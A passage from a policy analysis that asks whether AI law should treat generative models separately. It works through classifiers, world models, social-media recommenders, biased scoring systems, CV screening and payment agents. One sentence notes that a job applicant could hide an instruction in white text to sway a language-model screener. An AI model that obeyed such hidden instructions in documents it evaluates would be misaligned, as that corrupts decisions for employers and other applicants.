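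In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained the same language models both generatively and discriminatively. One version of each model was trained to generate the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In the other version, they replaced the output layer with a single list of weights (1,024 in the smallest model) that scored each option. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description, the smallest model got 78.5 percent right by generating and 81.0 percent by scoring. The model with 8 billion parameters got 95.5 and 95.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

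A language model adapted for scoring may not be hard to turn back into one that generates text. Sood and Savelka trained a small add-on and left the original weights frozen, so anyone who removed the add-on and restored the usual output layer would have the original model again. With the add-on in place, the model may generate poor text. *CLSGen* (2026) found that training a language model only to classify degrades the text it generates. An official would therefore need to know how the company had adapted the model and whether customers could undo the adaptation.

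Knowing that a classifier is generative doesn't reveal much about how well it works. In a 2025 comparison on nine datasets, Kasa and colleagues deleted random words from the input and measured how many they could remove before each classifier's accuracy score fell by 10 percent. Among the larger models, the discriminative one could lose 51 percent of the words. A generative classifier based on diffusion could lose 54 percent, but one that processed the text word by word could lose only 38 percent.

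Experts also disagree about which models are generative. BERT learns by guessing hidden words in a sentence. Kasa and colleagues call this training method "pseudo-generative" and group it with generative methods, whereas *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, classifies BERT-type models as not generative.

### The generative model inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, went in the other direction. A neural-network classifier produces a score f(x)[y] for each label y and converts the scores into probabilities:

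p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

The same scores can also define a joint probability:

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Z is the total of exp(f(x)[y]) over every possible input and label, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up the labels for one input gives the probability of that input:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the first formula. Every such classifier therefore implies a generative model with the same weights.

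The implied model can be badly wrong, as it is for the logistic regression spam filter. The filter's z is equivalent to a score of z for "spam" and 0 for "not spam". For an email containing "free", the scores are 1.387 and 0, and their exponentials, 4 and 1, add up to 5. For an email without the word, the exponentials add up to 1.296. The implied probability that an email contains "free" is therefore 5/(5 + 1.296), or 79 percent, although only 30 of the 100 emails contained it.

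Subtracting 2.197 from both scores whenever "free" appears would correct this. The exponentials become 4/9 and 1/9, so the spam probability is still 0.8, but the implied share of emails with "free" falls to the true 30 percent. Ordinary training scores a classifier only on its labels, so both versions score the same. A classifier that works well may therefore be useless for generating anything.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained one network to fit both p(x), how likely an image is, and p(y|x), how likely a label is given the image. To make a picture, they started from random noise and changed it in small steps toward a higher p(x). On a standard set of small photographs, the network labeled 92.9 percent correctly, compared with 95.8 percent for an ordinary classifier. Most of that gap came from removing one component of the network, which by itself lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy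 to 93.6 percent. The pictures were worse than those from the best dedicated generators by one common measure of realism and about as good by another.

Diffusion models later became the leading image generators, but the equivalence remained useful for other purposes. *Graph Size-imbalanced Learning with Energy-guided Structural Smoothing* (2024), for example, uses it to calculate an "energy" for each input to a classifier. The energy is low when the implied p(x) is high.

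A law covering every model that implies a p(x) would cover nearly every neural classifier. A law covering only models that can produce usable content would exclude ordinary classifiers but include the network that Grathwohl and colleagues trained, even if a company used it only to label photographs.

### An image generator that names dog breeds

Diffusion models can also classify. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, took a photograph of a dog, added noise, and had the image generator Stable Diffusion predict the noise, once with the prompt "Samoyed" and once with "Great Pyrenees". They repeated this with different noise and chose the breed with the lower average error. If each label is equally common, the probabilities are:

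p(y|x) = exp(−error for y) / Σ_y′ exp(−error for y′)

This is the classifier formula again, with the negative error as the score. Without further training, Stable Diffusion correctly identified 61.4 percent of pictures on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet reached 79.1 percent, while the best discriminative model in that comparison reached 81.2 percent. The method was slow, since Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture.

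Later work found a practical reason to classify with generative models. A discriminative model can rely on a shortcut, such as the collars in the cat-and-dog example, whereas a generative one has to model the whole input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two on five datasets where shortcuts fail. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, the generative classifier was right 90.8 percent of the time and a standard discriminative one 78.3 percent. On online comments, the generative classifier was less accurate overall (79.8 percent against 90.6) but more accurate on the group of comments that each classifier handled worst (61.4 against 53.3).

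A hospital might well prefer a generative classifier to a discriminative one for its tissue images. But both give the doctor a label, so there is no reason for rules about synthetic media to treat them differently. A medical device regulator would do better to ask how accurate a classifier is at new hospitals than what type of model it uses.

### A video model that produces no video

Unlike these hybrids, the Meta model described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) learns broadly but has no way of producing content. It was trained on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. The model predicts an internal representation of the hidden part, a list of numbers that summarizes it, instead of the pixels. It can therefore capture the path of a moving object while ignoring unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass. *A Tutorial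 on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this family of models, known as JEPA, as "removing generation altogether".

V-JEPA 2 can recognize actions and predict what someone in a kitchen will do next, though each task needs a small extra component. To control a robot arm, the developers added a part, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, that predicts how each movement would change the model's representation of the scene. The system samples possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and favors those that end closest to the representation of a goal picture. After several rounds, the robot makes the first movement and the system plans again.

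The team compared V-JEPA 2's planning with that of Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 8 of 10 trials, while Cosmos never did. Each model grasped a box in 2 of 10 trials. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement and Cosmos took 4 minutes. The results show that a model can guide physical actions without producing anything for a person to read or watch. They don't prove that video generators are bad at planning, because the trials were few and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

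V-JEPA 2 is not generative under a definition based on output. Its developers also joined it to a language model, and the combined system is generative because it answers questions about videos in text. The statistical line is less clear. V-JEPA 2 predicts a single representation, but *VJEPA* (2026), a similarly named variant, learns a probability distribution over future representations. That arguably makes it generative in the statistical sense, although it produces no content.

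Definitions based on generality also give conflicting results for V-JEPA 2. It fits recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, since it has about a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. But it fails the European Commission's test because it generates neither language nor images. It probably also falls below the test's compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Assran and colleagues' figures imply about seven years of work for a single A100 chip, which can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision, for a total of no more than about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

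A larger successor would soon pass that threshold. Suppose a company trained one with more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 1,400 times as much as the earlier model, and it could drive vehicles, run a warehouse and operate laboratory equipment. Like the general scoring model, it would fail the Commission's test, so the EU's rules on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, would cover it only if officials made an exception. California's SB 53 seems more likely to cover it because the law counts outputs with physical effects, though the model's many kinds of movement would still have to qualify as "generality of output".

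No such model is known to exist, though people are working toward one. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who helped create V-JEPA 2, left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the effort's funding at $1.03 billion. The methods are also improving. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a success rate of 89.7 percent on tasks involving physical contact, compared with 28.6 percent for earlier JEPA models. For now, the most capable general models all generate text, so an output test misses few of them, but that could change even if no developer tries to avoid the law.

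### When one model proposes and another selects

Many products combine a generator with a classifier. In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a language model proposes answers and a second model reorders them. Li and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions an earlier method that links the two parts more closely. Its image generator takes no prompt and would otherwise draw a random kind of object, so a classifier, which produces no pictures itself, steers it toward the kind the user wants.

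A classifier can make a weak generator much more capable by selecting its successful outputs. Suppose a model writes a working program for a difficult task in 1 of every 100 attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A classifier that reliably recognizes a working program would therefore raise the success rate from 1 percent to 63 percent. If the program is a tool for breaking into computers, testing the generator on single attempts would badly understate the danger, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal it.

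A classifier can also reduce the risk, as the filters on image generators do. In some systems, most of the skill is in choosing among candidates. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, starts from random movements, which any computer can produce, and uses the model's knowledge of the physical world to score them.

The component a law should examine depends on the duty it imposes. A copyright rule on training data should cover both components. A duty to mark synthetic pictures should fall on whoever supplies the finished product, since a picture needs the same mark whichever component chose it. Safety tests should cover the whole combination, with as many attempts as a real user could make. In a hiring tool that writes interview questions and ranks the answers, the ranking matters most to the applicant. None of these duties requires an official to decide whether the combination as a whole is generative.

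### Defining the category by output

Supporters of a separate category can answer most of these cases well by pointing out that a law doesn't have to adopt the statistician's definition. It can cover any product that gives people synthetic text, images, audio or video, whatever mathematics the product uses. An official can then check the product's output without examining its weights.

The reply works best if the law classifies a product by what it delivers. Classifying it by what its model can do often gives a different result.

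| System | Can the model generate content? | Does the user receive generated content? |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker built on a language model | Yes, if someone restores the output layer | No |
| Ordinary image classifier | Not usefully | No |
| Stable Diffusion naming dog breeds | Yes | No |
| V-JEPA 2 planning robot movements | No | No |
| V-JEPA 2 joined to a language model | Yes | Yes |
| Image generator steered by a classifier | Yes | Yes |

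Under the product test, premise 1 holds almost entirely for a narrow content law. Some borderline cases remain, such as the transcription and upscaling tools in the European Commission's examples, or models that generate protein sequences, which are neither text nor pictures in the usual sense. Legislators can deal with most of these by listing the kinds of content the law covers.

Classifying products by whether they output new content is much less useful for a general risk law, because a product can change category while its main risk stays the same. *CLSGen* proposes a model that returns a probability with an explanation in words. A lender who replaced a bare credit score with such a model would have a generative product, since applicants would receive new text, but their chance of being wrongly refused a loan might not change.

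The product test also leaves room for evasion. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) describes commercial models that take almost any data and a question, and return only probabilities, either for "yes" or for each option in a list. But a customer could ask which of several words should come next, add the most probable one to the text, and ask again. A language model writes in much the same way, so in principle a short program could turn a sufficiently capable decision model into a text generator. The generator might be slow and expensive, and the provider could limit such requests, but the provider's own product would still generate no content.

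A company could also use a language model to generate content before launch. This would make it easy to build the companion program that picks from ten million prewritten replies. A law worded like China's, which covers using generative AI to provide content to the public, might still apply to the program, but a law that covers only systems that generate content themselves might not. No one could tell from the finished product how the company had obtained the replies.

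Legislators can close part of this gap by covering any model that can generate content, even if the product built on it doesn't output any. The law would then cover the adapted reranker, but also every spam filter built on a language model, including filters whose users have no way to make the model write. It still wouldn't cover the successor to V-JEPA 2, which really would be unable to generate content.

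## Recommenders and classifiers that cause harm without generating content

A general risk law that covers only generative systems leaves out video feeds, credit scores and fraud detectors. Under premise 3, this omission is justified because such systems are less dangerous or because other laws already cover them. Most of the evidence about recommenders comes from experiments and lawsuits, while the evidence about classifiers comes mainly from investigations of particular systems, some of which did severe damage.

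### How a feed chooses what comes next

A feed usually starts by picking a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from millions of posts. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, watch it to the end, and so on. The platform then combines these estimates into a score:

score = w_like × p(like) + w_reply × p(reply) + …

The weights reflect how much the company values each action, and the posts with the highest scores appear first. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that platforms still choose content largely by this kind of predicted engagement. Each probability is a p(y|x), so a feed built this way is discriminative.

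*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X made its ranking code public in March 2023. The documentation at the time weighted a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it, compared with 4 percent and 2 percent for post B. Counting only these two actions, A scores 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175 and B scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If posts that make people angry attract more replies, these weights will favor them even though nobody at the company intended to promote anger.

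### What happens when researchers change the ranking

The best-known experiments found little effect on users' politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram over three months. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or content from like-minded sources also found no such effect. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the control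 group may not have seen its usual feed.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted specific posts instead of switching off the ranking. (*Science* published a later version in 2025.) They recruited US users of X in the summer before the 2024 election, and 1,256 people completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as polarizing. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving these posts down or adding more of them.

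Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise; the 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

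The language model in this experiment produced only scores. The posts participants saw came from X, and the researchers varied which ones they saw and how soon. But the researchers designed the ranking themselves, so their results don't show what X's own ranking does.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether X's ranked feed changes users' political views. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved an overall index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it raised by 5.5 percentage points the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People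 who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after the ranking is turned off. This might also explain the 2020 results, since those experiments only turned the ranking off. If they are right, a null result from turning an algorithm off is weak evidence that turning it on had no effect.

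A change in someone's political opinion, in either direction, isn't necessarily a harm. But lawmakers who worry about persuasive generated text are worried about this kind of influence, which here came from selecting posts. To be consistent, they would have to worry about both generated text and the selection of posts, or explain why the two differ.

The longest of these experiments also found small effects. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being or on support for political violence. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being either.

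These averages are only partly reassuring, because the participants were adults and a severe but rare harm would barely change an average. If a feed seriously damaged the health of 1 user in 10,000, it would hurt 10,000 people on a platform with 100 million users, but a study of 9,386 people would include, on average, about one of them.

### Findings and allegations about addictive design

Most of the lawsuits concern harm to children, whom none of these experiments studied. These lawsuits also concern features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which work with the ranking but are separate from it. Few of the cases have produced a decision on whether the design caused harm.

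| Proceeding | Result so far | Has anyone ruled that the design caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| First Los Angeles trial, against Meta and YouTube | Verdict for the plaintiff, March 2026 | Yes, a jury, for one user; both companies have appealed |
| Second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers | Settlements with all four companies | No |
| US states against Meta | Settlements worth up to $18 billion, August 2026 | No |
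| EU against TikTok, on addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Only provisionally |
| EU against Meta, on addictive design | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Only provisionally |
| EU against TikTok, on its recommender | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Only provisionally |

In the first trial, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial. The woman's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay because a US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what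 other people post. The verdict therefore doesn't show how much the ranking model itself contributed to the harm.

The second trial ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of the two plaintiffs two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the fear of a bad precedent, so even a very large settlement doesn't prove the allegations. A court did impose a $25 billion penalty on Meta in New Mexico, but for misleading statements about privacy and hate speech.

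The European Commission's cases rest on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In its first preliminary finding of 2026 against TikTok, the Commission argued that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission issued preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). The findings also covered personalized recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

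The November case is the most relevant to premise 3 because it is about the recommender itself. The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed supplies more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them. Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, they deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but the Commission's officials say that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager's mental health.

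If the officials are right, a system can cause this harm without any harmful content, generated or otherwise. A filter that examined each video separately would find nothing wrong. The Commission also says that TikTok's own remedies, such as refreshing the feed or tapping "not interested", work only temporarily. TikTok can still challenge these claims.

Martin also describes an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had tested changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, withholding them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. One member of that group was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The test shows that the company thought repeated exposure was enough of a problem to try a remedy, though this doesn't establish that the feed caused his death.

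### Recommenders that generate the next item

The ordinary feed is discriminative, but some platforms now use recommenders that are generative in the statistical sense. Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe Meta's HSTU, which treats a person's history as a sequence of items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. The model learns to continue the sequence, much as a language model continues a sentence. To find candidates, it predicts the next item. To rank them, it places each candidate at the end of the history and predicts what the user will do:

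p(action | history, candidate)

An ordinary feed uses the same type of probability, so even a recommender described as generative may rank discriminatively. Zhai and colleagues report that a version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved results in live tests by 12.4 percent.

OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, goes further by generating the recommendations directly. Each video has a code made of three numbers, each with 8,192 possible values, and videos with similar content have similar codes. The model generates a code one number at a time, and the platform looks up the matching video. Because there are about 550 billion possible codes, far more than there are videos, the model can generate a code that matches nothing. Kuaishou trains the model further with a reward for lists users are likely to prefer. According to the company's 2025 technical report, OneRec handled about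 a quarter of the requests on its two main apps and increased the time people spent on them by 0.54 percent on one and 1.24 percent on the other.

The user still sees a series of videos that already exist. A teenager who gets a hundred videos about dieting faces the same risk whether the platform scored candidates one by one or generated their codes. A law based on the statistical line would move the feed into a new category when the company changed its model, even if the risk stayed the same. Laws based on output, such as California's labeling law and China's 2023 Measures, wouldn't apply just because of the new design, since OneRec's immediate output is a code rather than text, images, audio or video.

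A recommender's size makes little difference either. Zhai and colleagues tested recommenders with training compute on the scale of GPT-3, the 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That amount of compute exceeds the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but a recommender of that size performs one task and generates neither language nor pictures.

Regulators still have two good reasons to take an interest. A recommender that is better at holding attention may also be better at causing compulsive use, so a platform should test its effects again before switching. The new design can also be harder to inspect. An auditor can read the weight an ordinary feed gives to replies and ask what happens if it is lower, but in OneRec much of that preference is spread through the model's parameters. If a platform also generated the videos, it would need to label them,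 but it would still be recommending them, so both sets of rules should apply.

### What classifiers decided, and what people did with it

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the officials had no information about why an application had received a high score.

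Tens of thousands of parents wrongly faced fraud accusations or demands for repayment, and the government has since recognized more than 40,000 as victims. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the risk model was discriminatory and unlawful. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, including keeping records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality.

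The model caused only part of this damage. It selected applications for review, but the tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and some victims came from those investigations. The sums were ruinous because, under a strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could therefore become a debt of tens of thousands. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

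Choosing applications at random under the same rule would still have ruined families, though without singling out foreigners. With a milder rule, the same model would still have selected parents unfairly, but most could have coped with the consequences. Regulating the model would therefore have addressed only part of the problem, and a definition based on generated content would not have covered the model at all.

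In the American health-care case, the bias came from what the developers had trained the model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the program. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

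The model didn't use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care, as intended. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Cost was therefore a poor proxy for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 percent. A generative classifier trained to predict cost could have had the same fault, and the same change of target could have reduced the bias.

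In October 2025, gun-detection software monitoring the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's bag of Doritos as a firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old. According to news reports and the school's account, district safety staff had already reviewed and canceled the alert. The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

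Staff reviewed the alert and caught the classifier's mistake, but their correction didn't reach the person who needed it. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but a school would also need a rule that nobody calls the police until someone has confirmed the alert. The student could have been shot because of a yes-or-no output. Classifiers that help armed forces choose targets can have even worse consequences.

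These three cases are enough to reject the claim that producing only a score or a label makes a system safe. They don't show that classifiers are more dangerous than generators on average, because investigators tend to study systems that have gone wrong.

### One rejected CV, two models

The comparison is cleaner if the decision stays the same and only the model changes. Suppose an employer screens CVs with a logistic regression:

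z = −2 + 0.4 × (years of experience) + 1.0 (if there is a degree) − 0.8 (if there is a career gap)

An applicant has three years of experience, a degree and a gap, so z = −0.6, which converts to a score of 0.35. The cut-off is 0.5, so the applicant gets no interview. Without the gap, z would be 0.2 and the score 0.55, which is enough.

The employer then replaces the regression with a language model and instructs it to answer "interview" or "reject". The model rejects the same CV. The applicant loses the same chance of a job, and if the gap in the CV was time spent caring for a child, the possible discrimination is also the same. Under a law on general-purpose models, the supplier of the language model may have new duties, even though the employer's decision has not changed.

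The main difference for the applicant is the explanation. With the regression, the employer can truthfully say that the career gap made the difference. The language model can write a much more readable explanation, perhaps that the applicant lacks leadership experience, but that may not be the reason for the rejection. An applicant who believes it might spend a year gaining leadership experience and get rejected again. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible explanation written by a language model may not meet that requirement.

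The auditor's job changes more. With the regression, the auditor can read the effect of career gaps directly from the weight of −0.8, and the applicant's name can't affect the score because it isn't an input. The language model takes the whole document as input, so the name, a hobby or the writing style could make a difference. An applicant might also hide an instruction in white text. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) compared more than 500 CVs with job descriptions, using language models that measure how well two texts match. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests.

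To measure the effect of a gap, the auditor has to send the language model many CVs with and without one. Suppose the true pass rates are 44 and 52 percent. With 100 CVs of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 points, but with 1,000 of each it very rarely would. The auditor must also repeat the test when the supplier updates the model or the employer rewrites the instructions. These are good reasons to require more testing of a language model than of a short formula. They apply equally to a large discriminative network that reads the whole CV and returns a number, because nobody can read the effect of a gap from its millions of weights either.

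Another check compares the pass rates of different groups. It works the same way for every model because it requires only the decisions and, in this case, the applicants' sex. If 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women pass the screening, the pass rates are 30 and 20 percent, and the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination.

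### How much other law already covers

Supporters of a generative category can accept all of this and still defend premise 3 by arguing that platform law and discrimination law already deal with feeds and hiring tools, so a new AI law should concentrate on what is new. The EU's legislators reasoned this way to some extent. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk under the AI Act, but the final Act left them off its high-risk list.

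The DSA defines a recommender by its function, as an automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide how prominently it appears. HSTU and OneRec are therefore recommenders in the same way as their predecessors. Four articles matter most:

- Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms, along with any options for changing them.
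- Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks every year. These include risks to minors, elections and mental well-being, and the platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute.
- Article 35 requires the same platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
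- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user.

As written, the EU's Digital Services Act covers large feeds better than any law on generative AI could. The TikTok case shows that officials can use the act against a ranking system even if every video is lawful. One official said the investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

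In practice, the protection depends on slow enforcement and on companies' assessments of themselves. Martin reports that officials spent two and a half years developing the means to investigate the feed, and the result is still preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission provisionally found that the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures, so a generator helped make the content and the platform delivered it.

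Article 38 may also achieve less than its drafters hoped. It lets people turn off personalization, but experiments by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning off a ranked feed doesn't reverse the changes in opinion it caused. Defaults matter too, since 76 percent of their participants had been using X's ranked feed, the default. The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would go further by prohibiting platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

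Smaller platforms have far fewer duties under the DSA, and an employer or bank using a classifier on its own applicants has none. Outside the EU, China has regulated recommenders since 2022, whereas plaintiffs in the United States have to base their cases on negligence and design to avoid Section 230.

For classifiers, discrimination law fills some of the gap. In the EU and the United States, it can apply to a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whatever technology it uses. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also objected to a separate rule that automatically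 rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement shows that a state can challenge a scoring model, and the rules around it, without an AI law, although it is not a court finding.

Discrimination law is weak here because someone has to notice the pattern, and a rejected applicant sees only one decision. The AI Act's high-risk rules would help by requiring documentation and oversight before anyone complains, but the rules for hiring and credit now don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

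Some harms from classifiers don't involve discrimination. A gun detector that mistakes snacks for weapons equally often for every group would satisfy the four-fifths test and still cause armed police to be sent to a school. A student wrongly flagged by the detector might be able to sue for negligence afterwards, but no discrimination rule would have required the school to test its procedure beforehand.

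The argument that other laws already exist also applies to generative AI. Fraud, copyright and defamation law already cover much of what people do with generated content, as Barrington argues about intimate images. A legislature that leaves out credit scores because other laws exist would need to explain why it doesn't leave out chatbots for the same reason.

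## Agents that cause harm by acting

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in its environment, such as booking a flight or deleting a file. Most agents now run on a language model, so a law on generative AI will usually cover them. According to Premise 4, duties written for generated content also fit these systems' actions. A language model produces only text, so this claim depends on how that text becomes an action.

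### From text to action

The developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which might search a database, send an email or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a function call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details the tool needs. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

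Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that most agents alternate between reasoning and acting. The reasoning is probabilistic, so the same request may lead to different tool calls on different days. The execution is generally deterministic, and the software carries out a mistaken call just as it would a correct one. They say the danger comes from an agent's "privileges", meaning its access to other systems, such as bank accounts or an electricity grid.

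A long task gives the model many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. The model receives the result of each step as input, so it can notice and correct some of its mistakes, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

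### One payment instruction, drafted or executed

A company owes a plumber €480. Its bookkeeping assistant misreads the invoice and writes:

pay(recipient="Mill Road Plumbing", amount=4800, currency="EUR")

In one version of the product, the software shows this line as a draft to a bookkeeper, who checks the invoice and deletes the extra zero. In another version, the software sends the instruction to the bank, and €4,800 leaves the account. The model and its output are the same in both versions. Only the software's next step differs, and that may depend on a single setting that the customer can change.

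The expected loss from such mistakes is:

loss = wrong instructions × share that nobody stops × loss per instruction

Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month and the assistant makes this mistake on five of them, overpaying by €4,320 each time. The company loses €21,600 a month if the assistant makes the payments itself, but €4,320 if it only drafts them and the bookkeeper catches four of the five mistakes. A bank rule that blocked every payment above €1,000 would prevent both losses, but smaller mistakes would still get through and the company would need another way to pay its larger bills.

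### Covered by the law, but by the wrong duties

The paying version meets most definitions of generative AI. Its language model probably counts as general-purpose in the EU. China's 2023 Measures apply if its maker offers it to the public. California's SB 942 also counts it as generative AI, but sets no duties for a system that writes only text. Supporters of premise 4 are therefore largely right about coverage.

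The duties do little about the mistaken €4,800 payment. Even if the marking duty covered the payment instruction, the bank's software would detect only that a model had written it, and the bank would still pay. A summary of the training data wouldn't help either. A filter for harmful content would let the instruction through because the same words would have been correct for a €4,800 invoice. More useful safeguards would be a spending limit, a person's approval for unusual payments, a record of what the agent did and a way to get the money back.

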